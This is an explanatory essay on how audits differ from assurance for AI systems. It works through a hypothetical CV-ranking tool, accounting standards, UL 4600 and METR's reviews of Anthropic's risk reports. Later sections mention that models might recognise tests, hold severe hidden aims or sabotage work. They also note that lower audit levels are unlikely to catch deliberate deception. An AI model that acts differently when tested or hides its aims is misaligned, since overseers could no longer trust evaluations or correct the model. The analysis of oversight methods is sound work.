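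Brundage and colleagues start from a broader term, "assessment", for any effort to determine the properties of an AI system or its developer. An assessment can involve evaluation, verification or both. Evaluation measures or analyses a property, such as the gap between women and men in the tool's rankings. Verification confirms a specific claim, such as the developer's statement that it ran a comparison before every release. An audit is a systematic assessment in which a qualified party examines evidence to provide assurance that information is accurate, that an organisation meets its standards, or both. An audit therefore supplies assurance, and Brundage and colleagues propose four levels to express how much.

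These accounts disagree about independence. NTIA uses it to distinguish audits from other kinds of assurance. Brundage and colleagues require it for audits of frontier developers, but their general definition of an audit requires only a qualified party. IAASB requires it for every assurance engagement, and says the practitioner cannot be the party under examination or an intended user of the report. If the retailer sends its own staff to examine the developer, ISO would call this a second-party audit, but it would probably not count as an assurance engagement under IAASB's rule.

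### Three proposed differences

Kim and colleagues also count audits as a major element of assurance, but they use "audit" more narrowly. In their account, audits examine a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, and are more punitive, looking for what is wrong. Assurance also examines the processes that produced those outcomes, continues throughout the system's life, and takes the more constructive approach of working with people to reduce risks.

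Kim and colleagues know that other researchers use the words differently. They chose "assurance" to encourage evaluation that companies might undertake voluntarily and use to improve. Their distinction is therefore partly a proposal, which examples of auditors who work differently don't refute. But they also present it as a description of existing practice, including in accounting, and that description can be checked.

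Their own framework for assurance has four parts:

- A responsibility matrix sets out how far each of six groups, from an organisation's leaders to the people its system affects, is involved at each stage of the system's life.
- An interview protocol provides questions for each group about each stage.
- A maturity matrix grades the process and the outcome separately, on a scale of lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading.
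- A report template combines the grades into an overall rating and adds recommendations.

One part of the maturity matrix covers whether a system suits the way people already work. If the ranking tool's developer never considered how recruiters read applications, the process grade would be the lowest possible. The outcome grade would depend on how well the finished tool fits recruiters' work, so an assessor would have to consider that recruiters stop reading after twenty names.

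The lowest overall rating means the assessor did not get enough access to judge the system, so readers can tell a system that failed from one the assessor could not examine properly. The assessor bases recommendations on the next grade up and checks on a later visit whether the organisation has followed them.

### A trial on two systems

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. At a private firm, they interviewed four people who had worked on a tool for tagging business documents. At a public agency, they interviewed seven people involved with a system for allocating housing assistance, including three who would use its output.

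The interviews revealed problems that an accuracy test would have missed. The firm's leaders had pushed for the tagging tool because they wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. Its designer described "building something that no one was asking for". Users received it poorly in testing, and the firm never deployed it. At the housing agency, a user wanted concrete information about the model's effects but had no way to get it. Three successive teams had worked on that model, and the same user found it hard to answer questions about work done long before.

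This is a good argument for examining process, and for doing so early, when mistakes are easier to correct. It is weaker evidence for the framework. The firm had already abandoned the tagging tool, and people who worked on a failed project can usually explain why it failed. Kim and colleagues also used those interviews to design the maturity matrix, then applied it to the same tool. They ran both trials themselves and did not compare the framework with another method.

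Kim and colleagues also did not collect information on outcomes in the trial, such as the data used or the models' recorded performance. They therefore tested only the examination of process, although assurance is supposed to differ from audit by examining both process and outcomes. Both trials were retrospective, so they could not show how assurance works when it accompanies a system from the start.

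They then interviewed six experts: three with experience at large financial companies, two lawyers at a large automotive company and the director of a non-profit. The experts heard a ten-minute presentation but did not use the framework. Most thought the framework was comprehensive and expected professionals to find it usable. One said several times that it was too general, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. Some warned that assessors could reach inconsistent judgements. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

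Kim and colleagues found these experts through their own professional contacts, industry organisations and referrals. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsored the university centre that helped fund the research. The researchers describe their evidence as exploratory. They say a proper test would follow organisations over several years and compare those that use the framework with those that do not.

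### What the accounting standards say

According to Kim and colleagues, an audit in accounting verifies a business's statements and records, while assurance examines the processes that produce them. Their source is a 2023 post on an accounting firm's blog, but the profession's own standards do not distinguish the two this way.

IAASB classes an audit of financial statements as a type of assurance engagement. Other assurance engagements differ from it mainly in what they examine, which may be greenhouse gas emissions, a company's internal controls or whether a software package is fit for its purpose. One of IAASB's examples is how well an organisation's procedures for hiring and training staff work. An accountant could therefore provide assurance about either the retailer's recruitment procedures or the ranking tool without examining the other. Financial auditors also look at processes, because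 estimating control risk requires them to consider how well the company checks its own figures.

IAASA's *ISA 200* (2023), the Irish edition of an international auditing standard, says that an audit's purpose is to increase users' confidence in the financial statements. The auditor has to look for material errors, but an audit that finds none has still served its purpose.

The standards partly support Kim and colleagues on timing. IAASA says that an audit does not provide assurance about a company's future viability, whereas IAASB allows other assurance engagements to cover forecasts, or controls for a production process that has not yet started. Accountants therefore confine the audit of financial statements to the past and let assurance extend to the future. But this distinction concerns the period that the conclusion covers, whereas Kim and colleagues are describing when the work takes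 place.

### Testing the differences on harder cases

An audit cannot be defined by what it examines, because that depends on the agreed scope. Audits for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates examine management processes, New York's bias audits examine outcomes, and audits under the Digital Services Act examine both. Kim and colleagues reserve "audit" for examinations of the technology and use "assurance" for those that combine technology and process. This leaves no name for an examination of process alone, such as the one the retailer commissioned when it sent an auditor to check the developer's releases.

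Assurance and audit still differ in how far the work has to extend. An auditor can stop at the edge of the scope, but whoever claims that the tool will work next year has to deal with anything that could make the claim false, such as a fault in the product or a careless release process.

Timing is not a much better way to tell assurance from audit. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by Google staff, proposes an audit that takes place before launch. Its objection to outside audits is that they tend to come after a system has harmed people. In the proposed audit, a team of employees clarifies the audit's aims, maps who is involved and what could go wrong, collects documents, tests the system, and reflects on the results.

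Their example is an imaginary consultancy that audits its projects against its own ethical principles. One client wants a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. The auditors notice that it may exclude people who express emotion differently, such as some people with autism. They and the engineers might plan to train the system on more varied faces and leave the automatic trigger off by default. Another client wants a tool to screen for child abuse, where a missed case could lead to a child's death and a false alarm could break up a family. That audit might lead the consultancy to cancel the project.

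Such an audit covers process as well as outcomes, takes place during development and ends in a plan for improvement. Kim and colleagues associate these three features with assurance, though they largely recognise that this kind of audit has them too. The projects are imaginary, so they show only that an audit of this kind makes sense, not that companies carry one out well.

New York's law also requires a bias audit before an employer uses a hiring tool, so even an audit of outcomes can take place before deployment. Audits can also be continuous. Brundage and colleagues want periodic examinations of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes quickly. Even in a continuous audit, each conclusion rests on the evidence available at a certain date, and people can use monitoring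 to learn when to stop relying on it. The developer's claim about next year differs because somebody has to keep supporting it until the year is over.

Purpose is the least reliable of the three differences between assurance and audit. A company that pays for a voluntary audit usually hopes to pass it, and Brundage and colleagues expect that passing would help developers win customers and get insurance. The IAASB defines internal audit departments partly by their work to improve an organisation's controls. Assurance also depends on looking for faults, as the recruiter's objection about photographed CVs and the failure of the Nimrod safety case showed.

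An emphasis on improvement can also weaken independence. Kim and colleagues want outside assessors to reduce conflicts of interest, but they also want assessors to work continuously with the people responsible for the system, and two of their experts asked for an ongoing partnership. An assessor who tells the developer how to retrain the ranking tool and later grades the result is partly grading their own advice. IAASB deals with this problem by treating consulting as a separate service. It allows an assurance report to include recommendations but requires them to be clearly separate from the conclusion.

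### Criteria and conclusions

CDEI's *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021) suggests a better place to draw the line. "Compliance assurance" compares a system with existing standards, while "risk assurance" is an open-ended inquiry into how the system works and what harm it might do. An auditor who reports a nonconformity has to identify the requirement that the developer failed to meet, whereas the recruiter who raised the problem of photographed CVs did not need a rule about photographs to do so.

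CDEI considers independent third parties essential for compliance assurance but not for risk assurance, where an outsider may still contribute expertise. It wants companies to use both kinds of assurance. For example, a developer might have its own red team look for bias in a tool and then have an outside body check the tool against a standard.

CDEI uses the word "audit" under both compliance assurance, where it places business audits, and risk assurance, where it places bias audits. New York's bias audit fits neither group well, because it is a prescribed calculation with no pass mark.

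Whether such a calculation is an audit depends on what counts as criteria. ISO expects an auditor to judge how far an organisation fulfils its requirements, and by that standard New York's exercise is closer to what Brundage and colleagues call an evaluation. IAASB defines criteria as benchmarks for measuring or evaluating something, and the city's formula could be one. The auditor's reported ratio would then be a conclusion, though much less useful than a judgement about whether the tool is acceptable.

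In all these cases, then, the auditor works from stated criteria and reports a conclusion about them. AI assurance in the broad sense can include work with neither feature, such as an open-ended search for failures. In accounting, every assurance engagement has both features, so they do not distinguish audits from other engagements.

### The ranking tool under both

The two documents about the ranking tool show the difference in practice.

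| | Assurance case | New York bias audit |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Will the tool misread fewer than 1 in 100 of the retailer's shop-floor applications next year? | How do selection rates compare between groups of applicants? |
| Criteria | The limit of 1 in 100 stated in the claim | The city's formula, with no minimum ratio |
| Who concludes | The developer argues for the claim, and the retailer decides whether to accept it | An independent auditor |
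| Timing | Before use, with updates when something changes | Within the year before use |
| Output | An argument with its evidence and remaining doubts | A report of the ratios, with a public summary |

The assurance case covers how accurately the tool reads qualifications, and the audit compares selection rates, so the tool could satisfy one and fail the other. It could read every qualification correctly and still select 40% of men and 30% of women, because it learned from biased hiring decisions. The assurance case would remain sound, but the impact ratio would be 0.75. The tool could also overlook a qualification in one application in ten, for women and men alike, and select 40% of each. The impact ratio would then be 1.00, although the tool made ten times as many errors as the assurance case allows.

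This results from the questions people chose to ask, and the retailer could swap them. It could write the limit of 1 in 100 into its contract and have an auditor test whether the current version meets that limit. The developer could write an assurance case for the claim that women and men will reach the top fifth of next year's list at rates within three percentage points of each other.

The two methods would still differ after the swap. The auditor would report whether the tested version met the contract's limit, and the retailer would still need a reason to expect the same of next month's version. The developer's case would have to give a reason to expect its own claim to hold for later versions, but the developer would have an interest in persuading the retailer. A retailer that cares about both questions could ask for both methods on each, if it can afford the work.

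### What depends on the choice of word

A developer can call almost any check on its own product "assurance". If it runs a few tests and publishes an encouraging summary as an assurance report, customers may believe that somebody has examined the product critically. Brundage and colleagues warn against letting AI companies "grade their own homework", which they say has a poor record in many industries. Kim and colleagues, who prefer the word "assurance", also worry that companies will use frameworks like theirs to look compliant without changing anything.

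EBSCO's reference article *Assurance Services* reports that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants defines assurance services as independent professional services that improve information for decision makers. The IAASB also requires suitable criteria, which vague expectations do not satisfy, and tells practitioners not to use the words "assurance" or "audit" inappropriately in reports on other kinds of work. The developer's encouraging summary would not meet these requirements.

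But the reply works only where people use the accountants' definition. The British government's definition, measuring, evaluating and communicating, does not require independence, and neither does NTIA's. Both require more than a reassuring statement, but a developer could satisfy them with its own tests. The objection is therefore fair when applied to "assurance" as the word is used in AI policy.

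Using the word "audit" instead would not solve the problem, as New York's in-house audits and invented data showed. Raji and colleagues call their internal process an audit, but they admit that employees share an interest with the company they examine. They warn that such audits could become exercises in reputation management.

Self-checks can still be valuable because employees can often see what outsiders cannot. Raji and colleagues point out that outside auditors may get only a model's outputs, while internal auditors can examine training data and earlier versions. If the retailer ignored the developer's own checks, it would lose some of the best evidence about the tool. The retailer needs to know that this evidence came from the developer, and it needs enough detail to challenge it.

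Calling the work "assurance" rather than "audit" may also have a practical advantage. Kim and colleagues hope that companies will be more willing to accept an examination intended to help them improve. Their trial provides little support for this. One of their experts doubted that companies would accept third-party assurance at all, and Kim and colleagues themselves conclude that the incentives do not yet exist. A company that fears what an outsider will find, or does not want to pay for the work, is unlikely to change its mind because of what it is called.

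The details of the contract matter more to the retailer than the title of the report. The developer could meet a requirement for "annual AI assurance" with a summary of its own tests, and might meet one for "an annual audit" with a certificate for its management system. The retailer should specify who will examine the tool, what limits the tool must meet and which records the examiner can see.

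## How an assurance case can be audited, and how an audit can serve as evidence

The retailer can use an assurance case and an audit together. An audit report can serve as evidence in the developer's case, and an outsider can examine the case itself, either to check that people have followed it or to judge whether its argument holds. Judging the argument is the hardest of these, because an auditor wants fixed criteria and there are hardly any for deciding whether an argument is good enough.

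| The outsider's task | A question about the ranking tool | How the outsider answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the developer, to provide evidence for the case | Did the developer test every version it released last year? | Compares a sample of release records with the contract |
| Audit whether people followed the case | Did recruiters read the photographed applications, as the case assumes? | Compares a sample of applications with the conditions in the case |
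| Assess the argument | Do the sub-claims and evidence justify relying on the tool next year? | Judges the reasoning |

### An audit report as evidence

Suppose the retailer lets the developer release new versions without asking, provided that its staff first rerun the 320 tests. The case then needs a sub-claim that they do so before every release, and an audit of last year's releases could support it. In the earlier calculation of audit risk, about 7.7% of clean reports were wrong, so a clean report with the same error rate would justify about 92% confidence that staff ran the tests last year. If the retailer has 95% confidence in each of the other three sub-claims, the chance that all four are true is about 79%. Even that figure assumes that staff will keep working as they did last year.

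The audit report must also address the sub-claim it is used to support. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, for example, might cover the same staff, but its auditors would not necessarily have checked whether anyone ran these particular tests.

An audit report may repeat evidence already in the assurance case. If the auditor read the developer's test log and the case cites the same log, the retailer sees two items of evidence in the diagram, but both come from the same source. A false entry in the log would mislead both the auditor and anyone who reads the case. An auditor who reran some of the tests would add new evidence.

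### Checking that people followed the case

An auditor can treat the conditions in a case as criteria. The case for the ranking tool assumes that about 4% of applications are photographs and that only one in a hundred photographs gets past the sorting software. With 20,000 applications a year, the retailer receives about 800 photographs. The auditor could draw 200 of them and count how many reached the tool. If the assumption is right, the count should be about two. If it is 20, photographs that reach the tool make up 0.4% of all applications. Adding that to the 0.93% bound from the tests gives about 1.3%, so the case no longer supports its limit of 1 in 100.

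The auditor can also check the structure of the case. Bloomfield and Rushby call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whatever the claims mean. In their method, checking validity means checking that the diagram is connected, that it has a single top claim, and that every branch ends in evidence or a labelled assumption. An argument is sound if its premises are also true, which no check of the diagram can establish. The Nimrod aircraft had a safety case, so an audit that checked only whether one existed would have passed it.

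### Why auditors may disagree about an argument

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, assessors review the developer's work rather than write the case again, but they may commission independent analyses that produce new evidence and lead to changes in the case.

Two competent assessors could disagree about the first sub-claim for the ranking tool, that the test applications resemble the ones the retailer receives. One might accept a comparison with a random sample of this year's applications. The other might object that the retailer plans to open shops in a region where applicants write their CVs differently. Neither would have misapplied a rule, because there is no rule for how close the resemblance must be.

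ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI, met this difficulty when it considered how to certify machines such as mobile factory robots. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, report on a workshop with engineers, accident insurers and people who write safety standards. They proposed assurance cases because existing standards did not suit AI. Those standards give each safety function a level based on risk and list measures for engineers to take at that level. At the highest level, a function should fail only once in 10,000 to 100,000 uses. But models trained on data commonly misclassify between one case in ten and one in a thousand, even after engineers have taken many precautions.

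An auditor can check every document that such a standard requires, but the reasons those documents show a machine to be safe remain unstated. This does little harm while the standard's assumptions hold, for example that safety functions are simple. A robot that plans its own way around a person breaks that assumption. An assurance case states the reasons in writing, so an auditor can question them.

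Adler and Klaes write that, ideally, different auditors would always reach the same result when assessing the same case, but the discussions found no objective criteria to ensure this. A defined process does not solve the problem. They cite a framework from Zenzic, a British organisation for self-driving transport, which explains how to assess a safety case but not when to accept one. They also doubt that calculating a level of confidence would help.

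Auditing such a case is also difficult in practice, because few people know both safety engineering and data science well enough to do it and because suppliers want to protect their intellectual property. A company that supplies a language model for the ranking tool could state what it guarantees about the model and keep the supporting argument secret, but the tool's developer could not then check that argument for mistakes.

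These findings come from discussion, not from an experiment in which several auditors assess the same case, so they do not show how often auditors would disagree. The workshop was about machinery. Adler and Klaes advocated assurance cases, so their admission about criteria is more credible because it counts against their own proposal.

They suggest that a regulator could set the first steps of every argument and turn the resulting claims into legal requirements. In their template, a developer must show that a model meets a target failure rate and that failures are as rare as reasonably practicable. For the ranking tool, two auditors would probably agree on whether 320 clean tests put the misreading rate below 1 in 100, but they could easily disagree on whether paying for a better tool would have been reasonable.

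Bloomfield and Rushby propose a related approach, in which experts would approve standard pieces of argument once, for instance about what a certain kind of software test establishes, and developers would reuse them. An assessor would judge only whether each piece fits the system and whether any arguments the developer has made from scratch are sound. This reduces judgement but concentrates it in the new parts of the case, which for AI could be most of it.

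### UL 4600 and what a list can guarantee

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is an American standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products. It is meant to make safety cases easier to assess. The developer must write a safety case that addresses a long list of topics, including road hazards, machine learning, encounters with pedestrians, maintenance and changes after release. Each topic includes prompts about things developers might overlook. An independent assessor then examines the case. The standard does not prescribe particular road tests or set a required level of safety for the vehicle.

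A list of this kind makes it hard to leave something out unnoticed. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system's design made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a marked crossing. If a list had included such pedestrians, the engineers would have had to design for them or write down why they had not. Similarly, a list for hiring tools might include photographed CVs, hidden text and career breaks, and the developer would not have needed a recruiter to point out the problem with photographed CVs.

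Two assessors using the list should also agree on whether the case addresses each topic. But the list cannot ensure that what the developer wrote under a topic is true, or determine how much risk the assessor should accept. A developer could write a page about pedestrians that satisfies the prompt but relies on a poor test. The assessor still has to judge the argument, and so still faces ExamAI's problem.

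No list can include a danger that nobody has thought of. UL 4600 deals with this partly through safety performance indicators, which are measurements attached to claims in the case. Adler and Klaes explain that these let a company check after launch whether its claims and assumptions hold. For the ranking tool, the retailer could track the share of applications that are photographs and review the case if that share rises above 4%. An indicator attached to the top claim, such as the rate of misreadings that recruiters find, could also reveal an unforeseen problem, but only after the tool had misread some real applications.

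In 2022, Adler and Klaes thought it was unclear whether industry would accept UL 4600 and similar standards. They also noted that a checklist takes less reasoning than an assurance case, so it can be quicker and cheaper. An assessor short of time may therefore treat UL 4600 as a checklist and stop when every topic has an entry.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports, which argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. These reports are similar to safety cases, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of them. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the redactions hid from other readers.

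In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with this conclusion but not with the argument for it. Much of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

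METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere, including METR's own tests of the model. Without that evidence, it would probably have disagreed. An audit against fixed criteria usually ends in a single finding, but a review of an assurance case needs separate verdicts on the argument and the claim. Readers who learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not know that it had found the company's evidence inadequate.

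Anthropic planned to revise the report in response, so METR published both its original review and an updated one, and recommended reading the original. METR added in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not considered whether Anthropic was right to leave the non-public evidence out of the report.

The reviews differ greatly in what the reviewers could see. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither. After Anthropic commented, the reviewers changed some wording and improved their methodology but kept their conclusions.

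### METR's own measurement of acceleration

METR's work, published on 5 November 2026, went much further. METR's task was to find out how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, and to review what the company had written about this in August. The speedup matters because models that help build their successors could shorten the time between generations, leaving people less warning of dangerous abilities.

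According to Bot Mutiny's news report *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked that member's work.

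Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each area, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model. METR also read a private version of the August report. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR did not try out the unreleased models, and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that it did not ask to.

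METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The team was not unanimous, even though its members had access to the same company, which gives some support to ExamAI's worry that auditors may not agree.

Most of the evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR could not tell whether Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or its models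 were less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, but considered that figure very uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

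METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and judged that the August report had understated the acceleration. According to Brinsa, Anthropic described the speed-up in the public version as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

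### What readers could not see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and its reason for removing this evidence was that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to tell readers where those conclusions depended on redacted material. It listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

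Readers can therefore examine the argument from the benchmark scores, but they have to trust METR on the rest. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check.

This limits what METR's work can contribute to anyone else's assurance case. An insurer could cite it as evidence that a well-informed outsider believes Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled. If the insurer's argument needs the doubling itself as a premise, the evidence that others can inspect supports anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. Summaries can also omit the conditions attached to a finding. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens with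 the claim that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, and leaves out that METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks.

### An audit, a case review or new evidence?

METR's review of the August report was a case review, in which METR started from the company's claims, compared them with the evidence and judged whether the conclusions followed. METR's measurement of acceleration was mainly new evidence, because METR chose its own methods and produced estimates that the company had not published. The review and the measurement supported each other, since METR could criticise the factor-of-two claim only because it had seen the figures behind it.

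Neither document was an audit in ISO's sense, though Anthropic's safety policy does contain something like a criterion, a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra also reports that Anthropic had written in a securities filing at the start of November that it might meet the threshold imminently.

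Two auditors could apply this criterion differently even though it includes a number. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may not be the period of fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. An auditor would have to choose the period, and a slower one makes the acceleration look larger. The policy also doesn't specify how much of the doubling AI must explain. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the rate to about 1.8 times the old one. One auditor might conclude that AI caused the doubling, and another that it fell just short.

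Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders should concentrate on producing evidence, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Outside investigators would form their own hypotheses and publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that other scientists could draw their own conclusions and judge the investigators. By that standard, METR's November work was a partial success. It produced evidence that nobody outside Anthropic had seen, but most of what mattered to its conclusions stayed private.

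Cotra's argument is persuasive for questions as unsettled as this one, but weaker where claims are already precise. The developer of the ranking tool claims a misreading rate below 1 in 100, and the retailer would benefit more from having an outsider check that figure than from an open-ended investigation.

### How to review a case

An auditor can trace each claim back to its source. METR did this when it found that Anthropic had counted the missing survey answer as a "no", and again when it compared the public statement about a factor of two with the private estimate. A reviewer of the ranking tool's case would ask where the figure of 4% for photographs came from. If it came from one week's applications in January, it may be wrong for the summer, when students apply.

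A reviewer can also rerun a random sample of the tests, such as 32 of the developer's 320. If the log gives false results for 32 of the 320, the sample has a 97% chance of including at least one of them. But the case depends on there being no failures at all, and if the developer concealed just one failure, the chance of finding it is only 10%. A rerun of this size that matches the log is therefore good evidence that the log isn't careless or largely invented, but poor evidence that not even one failure was concealed. The tool may also give different answers to the same application on different days, so the reviewer should repeat any test that disagrees with the log before accusing anyone of falsifying it.

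Reviewers should also search for defeaters. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes this easier because it sets out its argument as numbered claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe hidden aims that nobody has detected. The evidence for this claim includes experience with earlier models and an assessment of the present ones. A reviewer could ask whether both depend on tests that a model might recognise. If they do, a single defeater would weaken both, and together they would support the claim less than they appear to. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

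Another numbered claim is that the company has considered enough kinds of threat. This resembles what Bloomfield and Rushby call a side-claim, and it deserves particular attention because the rest of the section depends on it. A reviewer cannot tell whether it is true by checking only the threats in the report.

Reviewers can easily adopt the author's view of a case without noticing. They start from the developer's questions and may spend weeks checking the answers without asking whether the developer chose the right questions. The confirmation bias that affects people who write cases can then affect reviewers too. METR avoided this in its review of the February report. Anthropic had concentrated on whether a model could fully automate research, and METR objected that a model could greatly speed up research, and so add to the danger, well before that point.

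It is harder to avoid relying on a company's choice of measurements. Much of METR's published estimate depends on Anthropic's own version of the index, and the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR added other developers' models shows how much this choice can matter. METR reported both figures, so readers can at least see the effect. It also listed reasons why the true acceleration might be higher or lower than its estimate.

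Reviewers can protect themselves by writing down how the top claim could fail before they read the case, then checking whether the developer has dealt with each possibility. If two reviewers do this separately and compare lists, an item on only one list is a sign that both may have missed something else. It also helps to watch recruiters use the tool first, as it does for an impact assessment.

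## How far an outsider can rely on the conclusion

Suppose the developer of the ranking tool sends the retailer a clean report from an audit firm that the developer chose and paid. The retailer did not watch the audit, so it has to judge from the report how thorough the audit was and how free the auditor was to report problems.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants tell readers how thoroughly they checked by offering two levels of assurance. To give reasonable assurance, the higher level, an accountant works out where material errors are most likely, considers whether the company's own checks would catch them, and gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low. The accountant then states a positive opinion in the report, for example that, in all material respects, the developer compared results for women and men before each release.

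An accountant giving limited assurance mostly asks questions and looks for inconsistent figures, and investigates further only if something seems wrong. The accountant words the conclusion negatively, reporting that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the developer had released a version without the comparison.

How far the retailer can rely on that phrase depends on how much the accountant checked. If the developer skipped the comparison for four of its 40 releases, an accountant who checks three records at random has about a 72% chance of missing all four, and could then write the phrase truthfully. With 21 records, the chance falls to about 4%. The IAASB's standard for assurance engagements requires the report to summarise the work done, and the retailer should read that summary before the conclusion.

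Even reasonable assurance is not a guarantee. Brundage and colleagues describe a persistent "expectations gap" in accounting, where the public believes that audits rule out fraud but auditors promise less than that.

Accountants could use the same two levels for AI. In ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), Esther Mallowah, the institute's head of tech policy, says the existing standard can apply to AI but whether it is sufficient is debatable. ICAEW's members would gain work if the standard were sufficient. Without agreed criteria, the retailer would learn little from a report that nothing suggested the tool was unfair.

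### Four levels for frontier AI

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. At each higher level, the auditor sees more information and takes less on trust.

| Level | Duration | Access | Main methods | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a little internal information | Private tests, some red-teaming, interviews with key staff | Achievable, with early pilots done |
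| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Parts of the model's internal workings, samples of logs, safety cases, records of decisions | Rerunning some of the company's tests, deeper red-teaming, checking that the audited model is the one in use | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, and authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as the company makes them | Possibly early 2027 |
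| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, computing hardware, sites and staff at short notice | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections, attacks on the monitoring itself | Possibly late 2027 |

The last two dates were based on the assumption that large investments would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

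AAL-1 takes the name "limited assurance" from accounting, where the accountant does less work but still expects the company to hand over whatever that work requires. At AAL-1, assurance is limited because the auditor cannot get access to much of the evidence.

AAL-2 provides less assurance against deliberate deception than financial auditors seek, though a reader could mistake it for the equivalent of audited accounts. Financial auditors seek reasonable assurance that accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud, although fraud is harder to find. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 to find some errors but say they are less likely to detect deliberate deception.

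Some of the people who wrote the proposal would gain from its adoption. Several work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Miles Brundage, the lead author, founded AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier AI audits. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, its funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks, and employees of leading AI companies. Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute is not trying to be the auditor itself, though it plans pilot audits.

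### What a company could still conceal

Suppose a frontier developer states that it has trained no powerful models other than those it has disclosed. An AAL-1 auditor takes this on trust. An AAL-2 auditor reads a sample of records showing how the company allocated its computing power, but assumes that the sample is representative and that nobody is actively lying. Such an audit can expose sloppy work and cherry-picked results, but not a secret training run.

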